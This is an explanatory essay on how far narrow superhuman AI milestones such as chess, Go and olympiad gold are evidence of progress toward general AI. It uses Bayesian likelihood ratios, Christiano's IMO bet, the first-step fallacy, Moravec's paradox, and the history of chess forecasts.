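# What narrow superhuman milestones should tell us about progress toward general AI

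## The inference from one task to general ability

In artificial intelligence (AI), a milestone is a named task on which a machine first matches or beats the best people. The pocket calculator reached an early milestone by multiplying long numbers faster and more reliably than anyone alive, but nobody takes this as a sign that general intelligence is near. Many observers have drawn that conclusion from later milestones, such as victories at chess and Go. If they were right, the later tasks must differ from arithmetic, or the later machines from the calculator, in a way that justifies the conclusion.

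The difference cannot simply be that the later tasks are hard for people, because arithmetic is hard for people too. The forum post *Could a digital intelligence be bad at math?* points out that people struggle to learn arithmetic, while anyone with some skill in electronics can build a basic calculating circuit in a weekend. An engineer who finds a short mechanical procedure for getting the answer avoids the difficulty a child has in learning arithmetic.

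Two other features, both of which the calculator lacks, look more promising. A task might have no shortcut, so that any machine able to do it would also need abilities that many other tasks draw on. Researchers call a task AI-complete when they believe only a system with general intelligence could do it. Or a machine might succeed at a task its makers hadn't specially prepared it for, in which case whatever it used is probably available for other purposes too.

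Hauser (1993), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, argues that calculating is thinking, that his calculator calculates, and that it therefore thinks. Some people reply that it does not really calculate, but Hauser finds this weak. One objection is that a thinking thing needs many connected abilities. Hauser answers with a laptop that does the same arithmetic by the same procedure. It would be odd to say that the laptop calculates and the calculator does not, merely because the laptop can also run other programs. Hauser concludes only that his calculator does one kind of thinking, from which nothing follows about other kinds. Likewise, we can grant that a theorem-proving machine really does mathematics without knowing whether it could plan a journey.

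### Narrow, general and superhuman

A narrow system performs one task or a small family of tasks, and its makers would have to rebuild or retrain it to do others. Generality is the range of different tasks, including unfamiliar ones, that a single system can do or learn to do. It is a matter of degree, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) distinguish five levels of it in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they did so because they objected to classifying systems as either "narrow" or "general", and their levels reflect the breadth of tasks a system has mastered.

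Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, but published definitions set different standards. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems usable almost anywhere human intelligence would otherwise be needed. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, divide AGI into levels. Their "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and their "exceptional" AGI reaches the 99th percentile. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach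 to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, plan their safety work around the exceptional level. The median and the 99th percentile are far apart, so a claim that some milestone brings AGI closer means little unless the speaker specifies which definition they are using.

Morris and colleagues use "superhuman" for performance that exceeds that of every human, and they apply it to AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence and does nothing else. The word describes performance on a particular task. It does not show what kind of mind, if any, produced that performance, or how well the system would do on another task. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that bats interpret sonar better than any person does.

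Some notation makes the point exact. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes R(π, μ) for the score of a system π on a task μ. Over a set of tasks M, one can then report the system's best expected score, its worst, or a weighted average:

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

Here E[R(π, μ)] is the expected score on one task, p(μ) is that task's weight, and the sum runs over every task in M. On a hundred equally weighted tasks scored from 0 to 1, a calculator that scores 1 on the one arithmetic task and 0 on the rest has a best score of 1, an average of 0.01 and a worst score of 0. News of a milestone reports something close to the best score, but claims about general ability concern the average or the worst.

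The average depends on which tasks go into M and how much each one counts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the party claiming AGI usually chooses the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that every choice of tasks and weights is partly arbitrary, so no single scale of general intelligence exists. This is a serious objection to precise rankings but a weaker one to rough comparisons. A calculator scores far below a person unless nearly all the weight is on arithmetic, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

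### The argument and the fact about people behind it

The inference from a milestone to general intelligence usually has this form:

1. People who do task X well are generally able.
2. A machine now does X well.
3. So the machine, or the field that built it, is near general ability.

The first step is about people and the second is about a machine, so the argument needs the further premise that whatever makes skill at X a sign of general ability in people is also present in the machine. People who find the argument convincing rarely state this premise, perhaps because the first step is so familiar from ordinary life.

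The first step rests on good evidence. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. He found a correlation of 0.83 between classics and French, and of 0.51 between mathematics and music, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* reports that it has recurred across many cultures and populations. Modern intelligence tests typically combine 11 to 17 measures of abilities such as memory, basic mathematics and spatial reasoning. A single statistical quantity, the general factor or *g*, accounts for about half of the variation in scores (*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40 to 60 percent).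 However, *g versus c* notes that close inspection of the data often reveals low, zero and even negative correlations between individual test items.

Even among people, the pattern supports a weaker conclusion than the first step suggests. Suppose two tests are linearly related, with a correlation of 0.5. If someone scores four standard deviations above average on one test, as only a few people in a hundred thousand do, the best prediction for their score on the other is two standard deviations above average. That is roughly the top 2 or 3 percent, which is very good but far below the level of a world champion.

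Psychologists still disagree about why the correlations exist. On the most common interpretation, *g* reflects a real general ability that raises performance on every test. A rival account, the sampling model, explains them without a general ability. In this model, as *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes it, any two tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes, and this overlap is enough to make the scores correlate.

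Which account is correct matters little for machines, because both attribute the correlation to something inside the people who take the tests. To multiply two long numbers mentally, a person has to hold intermediate results in memory, concentrate, and follow a procedure that a teacher explained. Her success is evidence of working memory, concentration and the ability to understand instructions, all of which help with other tasks. A calculator gets the same product from a circuit that needs none of these abilities.

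Another reason for caution is that a correlation between abilities describes a particular population, and people share a biology and, for the most part, similar kinds of upbringing. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* suggests that another species may show a comparable pattern, but pigeons also share a common design. Machines in general don't, so an engineer can build one that plays superb chess and cannot add, or the reverse. The correlation between chess and addition across machines therefore depends on what engineers have chosen to build. Machines of similar design may still show such correlations, as language models do, but this has to be measured. Burnell and colleagues, whose own tests start from human psychology, think that some aspects of human cognition will probably be irrelevant to artificial systems, and that those systems will probably have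 processes that people lack.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that nobody should generalize from one capacity of an AI system to its overall abilities. On their view, a high score on an IQ test does not establish broad ability, nor does a bizarre mistake on an easy task rule it out. This is sound advice when we don't know how a system works, but it is too strict as a universal rule, because knowing how the system works can justify the inference. If a system performs one task using mechanisms that many other tasks also require, and nobody built those mechanisms for that task alone, then its success is some evidence about how it would do on the others.

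### Three conclusions that people run together

In the third step of the argument, the phrase "the machine, or the field that built it" covers at least three claims: that this system is general, that its method will extend to other tasks, and that AGI will arrive sooner. Each needs its own evidence, because any of them can be true while another is false.

Generality is the easiest to check, because one can give the same system other tasks. A calculator, for example, fails at anything other than arithmetic. Burnell and colleagues propose testing systems on ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would use questions the system has not seen before and compare its results with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They expect that a system below the median person on even one faculty would struggle in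 at least some real situations. A milestone covers a small part of one or two of these faculties.

The calculator's record is more interesting as evidence about the method. Hauser's laptop, like Cal, is a digital machine that follows explicit instructions, but it is programmable, and a programmable computer can in principle imitate any machine that works in discrete steps. Someone who saw early calculating machines and predicted that digital computation would spread to a vast range of other tasks would have been right, even though no calculator ever became general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a similar forecast from 2005, in which the futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote that narrow AI would "continue to become less narrow" as developers refined and combined their methods. Judging such a forecast requires knowing what the method needs, such as exact rules, large amounts of data or an automatic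 check on the answers, and how many other tasks can provide it.

How much a milestone should change a person's forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on what they expected beforehand. Someone who already expected the milestone that year has little reason to change their forecast, however impressive the achievement. A narrow system whose method extends to nothing else could still bring AGI forward if it attracted money and researchers to the field or sped up the design of computer chips. A method might also extend to dozens of new tasks without changing when AGI arrives, because the obstacles lay elsewhere.

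### Three kinds of system

How strongly a milestone supports any of these claims depends heavily on how the system works. Most well-known milestones came from one of three kinds of system.

In a hand-built search program, the programmers write down the rules of a game and a formula for scoring positions, which in chess counts such things as extra pieces and a well-protected king. The program works through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scores the final positions with the formula, then works backward to find the strongest first move, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, worked this way. Hernández-Orallo observes that such systems contain so much built-in knowledge of the task that one could fairly credit Deep Blue's victory over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to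 the research team and its powerful computer. The search procedure carries over to other games if somebody writes new rules and a new formula, but it offers very little help with a task such as translating a letter.

A self-play system learns to judge positions by playing complete games against itself. It uses a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, which start out random. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win, and these outputs guide a search. After each batch of games, the training program adjusts the network so that its outputs come closer to the moves the search preferred and the results of the games. Over millions of games, the play becomes superhuman. AlphaZero learned this way, while its predecessor AlphaGo also studied records of human games. DeepMind used the AlphaZero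 procedure for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each, so every resulting system stayed narrow. The procedure also needs exact rules that let a computer play the game quickly, and an unambiguous winner. Few tasks outside games offer both.

A large language model is first trained on text instead of a single task. It learns to predict each next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous and varied body of writing. To predict well across legal judgments, recipes and physics textbooks, it has to learn a good deal about all of them, and it can then attempt almost any task that a user can put into words. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. This works especially well in verifiable domains,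 such as formal mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. The resulting model is often jagged, meaning expert at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder. When a language model reaches a milestone in mathematics, the same system can also draft a contract or explain a recipe, which no chess computer could do. But the milestone doesn't show how well it does those things, or whether there was transfer, meaning that the training that made it better at mathematics also made it better at anything else.

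## How much one milestone can prove in principle

If the way a machine works affects how strongly its success counts as evidence of progress toward general AI, Bayes' rule lets us calculate by how much. This basic result of probability theory takes how probable a hypothesis seemed before an observation and how well the observation fits it, and gives how probable the hypothesis should seem afterward.

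### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest with odds. The odds on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 25 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 3. Write H for the hypothesis, E for the new observation, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. Then:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

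The fraction in the first brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds, a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

When H is "this system is general" and E is a milestone, the top of the fraction is rarely controversial, because a system about as able as a person at most things would probably reach the milestone too. People disagree about the bottom, which is the chance that a system without general ability would also have succeeded. For multiplication that chance is close to 1, so the ratio is too, and a calculator's speed is almost no evidence that it is general. If no narrow system could do a task, the chance is zero, and a single success would prove that the system is general.

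The rule also limits how much an expected success can raise the probability of H. After E, that probability can never be higher than P(H) divided by P(E). Suppose someone thinks AGI is 25 percent likely within fifteen years and a certain milestone is 90 percent likely this year. If the milestone happens, they cannot reasonably raise their probability of AGI above 28 percent (0.25 ÷ 0.9).

Finally, the possible new opinions, each weighted by how likely it is, have to average out to the old one:

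P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

So a person who would raise their estimate if a machine succeeded has to lower it, at least slightly, if the machine does not.

### A task that seemed to require general intelligence

Suppose many experts believe that a certain task requires general intelligence, and we give this claim, R, a probability of 0.8. A laboratory then enters a system that nobody outside the laboratory has seen. We give the claim that this system is general, G, a probability of 0.05. We also assume that R and G are independent, so learning whether one is true would not, by itself, change the probability of the other.

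A general system succeeds with probability 0.9. A system that is not general succeeds with probability 0.2 if the task does not require generality, and never if it does. Success can therefore come about in two ways:

- The system is general: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045
- The system is not general, and the task never required it: 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.038

Suppose a system has a 0.05 probability of being general, and would reach the milestone with probability 0.9 if it is general and 0.04 if it is not. The overall probability of success is then 0.045 + 0.038 = 0.083. If the system succeeds, the probability that it is general rises from 0.05 to 0.045 ÷ 0.083, or about 0.54. The odds form gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.04 = 22.5, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into odds slightly better than even.

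Most of that rise comes from the experts' belief about the task. Only the probability of R varies in the table.

| Probability that the task requires generality | Chance that a non-general system succeeds | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is general, after success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 22.5 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 450 | 0.96 |

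Someone who is nearly certain that a task is AI-complete will therefore be nearly certain, after a machine succeeds at it, that the machine is general. If they were wrong about the task, they will be wrong about the machine too. The success should also make them less sure that the task is AI-complete. In the case with a prior of 0.8, the probability of R falls to 0.43, because it is now a serious possibility that the task was easier than anyone thought and a narrow system did it.

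Now suppose engineers inspect the system and find that it can do nothing else. The milestone had raised G by about half, but G now falls to zero. The only remaining explanation is that the task never required generality, so R also falls to zero, and people have learned something about the task.

Inspection is often less conclusive than that. Suppose the engineers can only test the system on a second, unrelated task, which general systems pass 90% of the time and others pass 10% of the time. If the system fails, G drops from 0.54 to 0.12 and R drops to 0.09. If it passes, G rises to 0.91. A simple follow-up test can therefore matter almost as much as the victory that prompted it.

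Sometimes observers know how a machine works before it wins. Douglas Hofstadter had predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, but anyone who had read about the chess computers of the 1990s knew that they did not have it. For those readers, G was close to zero from the start, so a win could only be evidence against R.

### What one forecaster expected to learn from a gold medal

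Forecasters seldom write down in advance how much a milestone would change their views, but Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, did so in 2022. In November 2021 he had debated the pace of AI progress with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thought sudden leaps were more likely than Christiano did. They disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six problems for secondary-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put his own probability at 8 percent and Yudkowsky's at 16 percent or more.

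Christiano guessed that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to 40 percent. That changes the odds from 1/3 to 2/3, a likelihood ratio of 2. (Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) He also thought it might raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a very rapid climb to abilities far beyond human ones, from 30 percent to 50 percent. That changes the odds from 3/7 to 1, a ratio of about 2.3.

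Both ratios are far below the 22.5 of the invented case, partly because they concern different hypotheses. Christiano was asking when AI would transform the world, and a machine might win gold even if that happens late. Combined with his 8 percent, a ratio of 2 means he gave gold a 12.8 percent chance if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and a 6.4 percent chance if it was not.

His figures also fix what he should have concluded if no machine had won. Write x for his probability of transformative AI by 2040 in that case:

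0.25 = 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × x

x = 0.218 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.237

Four olympiads without a gold medal should have lowered his estimate from 25 percent to about 23.7 percent. Drops that small are easy to overlook, but a forecaster who makes every large upward revision and skips all the small downward ones will end up with estimates that are too high.

The bet's outcome was also evidence about the forecasters. Yudkowsky had given gold a probability of 16%, twice Christiano's 8%, so a gold medal would favor Yudkowsky by a ratio of 2, which Christiano called one bit of credit. No gold would have favored Christiano by a ratio of about 1.1 (0.92 ÷ 0.84), or an eighth of a bit.

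Christiano thought the result would have little bearing on several questions. He did not expect to learn much about deep facts about intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. He also did not expect to learn much about extrapolating trends, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. The result would not test his view that progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving, and the field's low economic value made it a poor guide to investment where more money is at stake. A bronze or silver medal would not change his mind at all. He thought those much more likely, at perhaps 20 percent.

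Christiano first suggested that anyone who trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. Some readers thought this gave a single bet too much weight. One commenter preferred a factor of about 1.05, and wanted it to depend on details such as whether the medal came in 2022 or 2025. Christiano largely agreed. He replied that the bet compared a few hours' thought by each man, which is weak evidence about their overall views of AI, and that it overlapped with other things people already knew about them.

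A more technical objection concerned the denominator of the likelihood ratio. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, argued that a narrow program might win gold. Problem setters don't mind if a problem can be solved by brute calculation that would take a good contestant many hours, but a computer can do that calculation. The commenter noted that five of the six problems in 2015 were of kinds that specialized solvers might handle, so a program with no hope of solving the sixth might still score 35 of the 42 points. Christiano accepted much of this. He said that solving the hardest problems and winning gold are closely correlated among people, but that the correlation looked noisy for machines. This was why he put the chance of a machine winning gold as high as 8 percent, while he put the chance of one solving the hardest problem at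 only 4 percent.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores from language models, which solved five problems and missed the hardest. One commenter at first doubted that OpenAI's announcement met the terms of the bet, but a prediction market on the question later resolved yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. He had said beforehand that a gold medal without the hardest problems would shift his view in the same direction but by less, so by his own account a ratio of 2 is somewhat too high for what happened. Another commenter admitted that they had by then lost track of which underlying views had produced the disagreement. This is a common problem with bets on milestones, which define the event clearly but not the theories it was supposed to test.

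### The first-step fallacy

Christiano's critics argued over the size of the ratio. An older objection is that the ratio is close to 1 for most milestones. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on automatic translation, described how researchers had solved many problems in their first year and come to feel that a working system was close. He called this an illusion, because the problems they had solved were the simplest ones and the few that remained were very hard.

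In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) traced the same pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty through game playing, problem solving and translation. For instance, after a geometry program proved some elementary theorems in 1959, its developer wrote that hardly any expert would now deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Machines did not do so in that time. When two computer scientists defined progress as movement toward the ultimate goal, Dreyfus replied that by this standard the first man to climb a tree had made progress toward flying to the moon. In a later letter to The New York Review of Books, he described the apparent successes of the 1960s as "solutions of very specific problems with no possibility of generalization."

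In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the argument for the age of neural networks. She lists four mistakes that lead people to expect human-level AI too soon. The first is to assume that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, which she calls the first-step fallacy, following Dreyfus, who took the term from Bar-Hillel. She also quotes a version of the moon comparison from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, in which the climber is a monkey. Her examples of supposed first steps are Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the obstacle people keep overlooking is common sense.

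The monkey comparison works because the monkey would have got up the tree whether or not climbing could ever reach the moon. It doesn't depend on distance, since the monkey really is nearer the moon at the top of the tree. Let H be the hypothesis that this method, taken further, leads to general intelligence. The first-step objection is that an early success is about as probable if H is false as if it is true, because many methods can solve easy problems, including methods that would never lead to general intelligence.

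The objection is strong in this form, but the ratio can be exactly 1 only if failure would also have been uninformative. If a method that leads to general intelligence is certain to pass the first easy test, and a dead-end method passes it nine times in ten, the ratio is 1.11. A probability of 5 percent for H then rises to 5.5 percent, which is some evidence but far too little to justify announcing a revolution.

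In Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque discusses a reason why early success might be so common among dead ends. Engineers often start with a simple case and strengthen the design step by step, as when they reinforce a bridge to carry a heavier load. He argues that this works badly where the cases have a long tail, meaning that many of them are extremely rare individually but matter when taken together. For example, a translation program might learn the thousand most common kinds of sentence and get half of everything right. If the other half consists of a million rare kinds, each needing its own solution, the program's makers have done only about a thousandth of the work.

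### Moravec's paradox

Another objection concerns how people choose milestones. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could match adults fairly easily on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them the perception and movement of a one-year-old was still difficult or impossible. He explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make the human brain extremely good at both. Abstract reasoning is recent, and Moravec thought it seems difficult only because people are still bad at it. Mitchell adds that people are mostly unaware of how complicated their own perception is. She responds to DeepMind researchers' description of Go as one of the most challenging domains by asking who finds it challenging.

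Moravec's paradox concerns the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a narrow machine would reach the milestone. People tend to pick milestones that are hard for humans, assuming that a narrow machine would be unlikely to reach them. If Moravec was right, narrow machines often have a good chance at these tasks, so the ratio is smaller than it looks. A robot that could find its way around a stranger's kitchen would then be better evidence of generality than a champion chess program.

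*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) offers a more careful version of this argument. Erdil points out that a skill's age alone does not explain how hard it is for machines, because basic communication is ancient and yet computers exchange information far faster than people can. He expects a skill to be hard for machines when it is old and has also mattered enough for survival and reproduction to be under strong selection. Such selection leaves people with similar ability. Nearly everyone walks well, whereas the best mathematicians may be ten times as productive as typical ones. As a rough test, Erdil proposes that the wider the gap between the median person and the best with equal training, the sooner machines should take over the task. Superhuman milestones attract attention largely because champions are far above everyone else. If the test is right, such milestones will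 tend to come early and be weak evidence of generality.

Narayanan (2026), a computer scientist, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested whether the pattern exists. A proper test would take a broad sample of tasks and compare their difficulty for people with their difficulty for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers find these boring or hopeless and leave them out. They discuss only tasks that are easy for one side and hard for the other, which guarantees a negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines. He also notes that vision was a standard example of the paradox until about 2012, when neural networks suddenly became good at recognizing objects. He thinks it is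 more useful to distinguish closed domains with fixed rules from open ones, where a machine may have no quick and accurate way to check its answers.

The criticism of the sampling is right, and it removes most of the support for Moravec's paradox as a general law. Erdil's version is more specific, and he used it to make a forecast. In December 2024 he expected machines to take over software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research before plumbing, car repair and surgery. AI has since advanced much faster in mathematics and programming than in that manual work. But work in both fields is also easy to check, so this progress fits Narayanan's explanation about as well as Erdil's. A better test would be a skill that evolved recently but is hard to check. Erdil lists novel writing and parts of senior management among the work likely to be automated early, while Narayanan's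 reasoning suggests that such work should lag.

Which side is right may not matter much for judging milestones. On either account, how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how likely a narrow system is to succeed at it, so forecasters need another way to estimate that chance. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) describes two. One is to extrapolate from what machines have done so far. The other is to reason from more basic facts, such as the resources the human brain uses, how much training data a field has, and how expensive it is to check whether an attempt succeeded.

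### Telling a path from a tree

A critic can dismiss any achievement as no progress toward general AI. The mathematician and AI researcher Seymour Papert (1968) objected to this in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, asking how Dreyfus measured progress when he called the field stagnant and how much progress would refute him. Papert wrote that knowing a limit exists somewhere has no bearing on research unless someone says where it is. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) made a similar objection in *AI Risk Skepticism*, that skeptics renew their doubts about progress toward generality at every step, as when they attribute success at chess to brute force.

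In Bayesian terms, the critic Papert had in mind gives every possible milestone a ratio of 1. This is hard to defend, because it implies that a general system is no more likely than a narrow one to succeed at anything, which contradicts what "general" means. A critic can avoid the problem by saying in advance which achievements would have a high ratio. Explaining chess by brute force is also legitimate when the machine does work that way, since the same kind of inspection brought G down to zero in the invented case. But it is an evasion to give that explanation for every machine without inspecting it.

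Dreyfus was less evasive than Papert suggested. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas and held that digital computers could be programmed for two of them, rote association (such as learning nonsense syllables) and simple formal systems (such as elementary logic). Another area consisted of everyday activities without fixed rules, including using natural language and guessing riddles. He accepted these as milestones of real intelligence and predicted that no digital computer would reach them. That definite prediction was wrong, since language models run on digital computers and converse fluently. Dreyfus put the limit in the wrong place, but Bar-Hillel's warning about early successes on easy problems doesn't depend on where the limit lies.

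Papert also accused Dreyfus of ignoring quantity. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without asking what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do. This criticism has held up well. A method can seem hopeless for years simply because nobody can yet run it at the necessary scale. Its early failures are then weak evidence, just as early successes are.

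Some methods do lead toward general AI, and they can be recognized by their breadth. The same system, or a larger version of it, keeps succeeding at further tasks that nobody prepared it for, whereas other methods get better at the task they were built for and then stop. Each such success is much more probable if the method leads toward general AI than if it doesn't, so it has a high likelihood ratio. Deep Blue, one of Mitchell's three examples, never got beyond chess. GPT-3, another of the three, led to larger models of the same general kind that also write software and solve olympiad problems. It was reasonable in 2021 to doubt that this would happen, but applying the first-step objection to GPT-3 and Deep Blue with equal confidence ignored how different the two machines were.

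Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan around assumptions nearly opposite to the tree-climbing picture. They see no fundamental obstacle that would stop systems built with current methods from exceeding human level. They also assume that general capabilities will not jump abruptly so long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They adopted these working assumptions for safety research partly because it would be dangerous to be unprepared if they were true, so the assumptions are not independent evidence against Dreyfus. Growing breadth can also mislead if developers add each new task by hand. For example, a company can cover fifty games by training a separate model for each, without making any one model more general.

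### Why several milestones can count as one

When milestones come in quick succession, it is tempting to multiply their likelihood ratios together. Three events with a ratio of 2 each would turn odds of 1 to 3 into odds of 8 to 3, or from 25 percent to 73 percent. This is correct only if the events are independent once we have settled whether the hypothesis is true. Otherwise the second ratio has to allow for the first event:

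new odds = old odds × ratio for E₁ × ratio for E₂ given E₁

If the same method produced both successes, the first already made the second likely whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the likelihood ratio for the second will be close to 1.

Another invented case shows how large the difference can be. Let H be "AGI will arrive by 2040," with a probability of 0.25. Let M be "researchers now have a method that works wherever a computer can check the answers." Suppose M has a probability of 0.6 if H is true and 0.3 if H is false, and that H is connected to the milestones only through M. A machine succeeds at each of three checkable tasks with probability 0.9 if M is true and 0.1 if M is false.

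The first success then has a likelihood ratio of (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), which is 0.58 ÷ 0.34, or about 1.7. The ratio for all three successes together is (0.6 × 0.9³ + 0.4 × 0.1³) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.1³), or just under 2, which raises the probability of H to only about 40 percent. The second success multiplies the odds by 1.15 and the third by 1.02. Someone who treats the three successes as independent will instead cube the first ratio, get almost 5, and overestimate the probability of H at 62 percent.

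More tasks of this kind would hardly help. However many the machine completes, the ratio can never exceed 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2, because these successes can at most establish that the method exists. AlphaZero's mastery of chess, Go and shogi is a real example. The second and third games made it very clear that the procedure worked for board games with exact rules, but added much less evidence about tasks without such rules.

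The olympiad bet contains a similar dependence. A system from Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, a year before the gold. Suppose that Christiano's 20 percent for bronze or silver covered only cases where no gold followed. Then a first medal of any color should have raised his probability of an eventual gold from 8 percent to 8 ÷ 28, or about 29 percent. If his probability of transformative AI by 2040 was 40 percent given a gold and 25 percent given a lesser medal with no later gold, the first medal should have moved it to roughly 29 percent. The later gold would then have multiplied his odds by about 1.6 instead of 2. Although he had said that silver would not change his estimate if it were the final result, a silver followed by gold would already have provided part of the evidence.

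A single milestone can be strong evidence of progress toward general AI if the narrow explanation for earlier successes made it improbable. If people attribute nine victories to a method that needs automatic checking, a tenth in a field that allows such checking will add little evidence. A first victory in a field without such checks, by the same system and without special preparation, could add more than the previous nine combined.

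## Predictions about chess and Go

Since the earliest days of computing, people have predicted what a machine would need to become a champion at chess or Go. Machines now play both games better than any person, so we can check those predictions. Most of the predictions covered both when a machine would win and what kind of machine it would have to be, and several forecasters got one right and the other wrong.

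### Chess as a sign of intelligence

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play chess. He wrote that if a machine played skillfully, people would have to either accept that thinking could be mechanized or narrow what they meant by "thinking."

Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were writing a chess program, said in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor." A chess game has far too many possible continuations for a machine to examine them all, so they expected a strong program to pick out a few promising moves, as people do.

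In a 1957 talk quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. They pointed to computers that already designed small electric motors, composed music and played a fair game of checkers.

Simon's 1957 chess prediction took forty years to come true. In *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a 1996 news story in The Spokesman-Review, he said he had not understood that computers would match people through brute force rather than selectivity. But in an email exchange with Rapaport (1998), he called the 1957 predictions a highly successful exercise and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

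The mistake about method matters more than the thirty-year delay. If a program had won by choosing moves as people do, its makers might have learned something about how people solve many kinds of problems, which was why they had thought chess so important.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the boldest prediction in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which was that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. He imagined such a program saying that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He thought real intelligence depends on being able to step outside a task and examine it, and that a program with this ability could not be confined to one game. He was also influenced by research showing that chess experts recognize what kind of position they are looking at and what kind of plan it calls for, and do relatively little searching.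 The best programs of the time searched a great deal and played like good amateurs.

Simon and Hofstadter both started from a reasonable account of how people play chess, but neither had shown that a machine would have to play the same way.

### How Deep Blue won

Deep Blue lost a match to world champion Garry Kasparov in February 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997. In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, describes how it worked.

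In computer chess, a ply is one move by one player. A typical position offers about 38 legal moves, so looking 12 plies ahead means considering 38¹², or roughly 10¹⁹, positions. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so this search would have taken it more than a thousand years.

A technique called alpha-beta pruning makes most of this work unnecessary. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it ahead, and then finds that the opponent has a reply to move B that secures at least a draw. The program can drop B immediately, because the opponent's other replies could only make B worse. This gives the same answer as a full search, but it cuts the effective number of choices at each ply to about the square root of the actual number. By Hsu's figures, the 12-ply search shrinks to about 4 billion positions, which Deep Blue could examine in about 20 seconds. Deep Blue also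 followed some lines of play to 40 plies or more.

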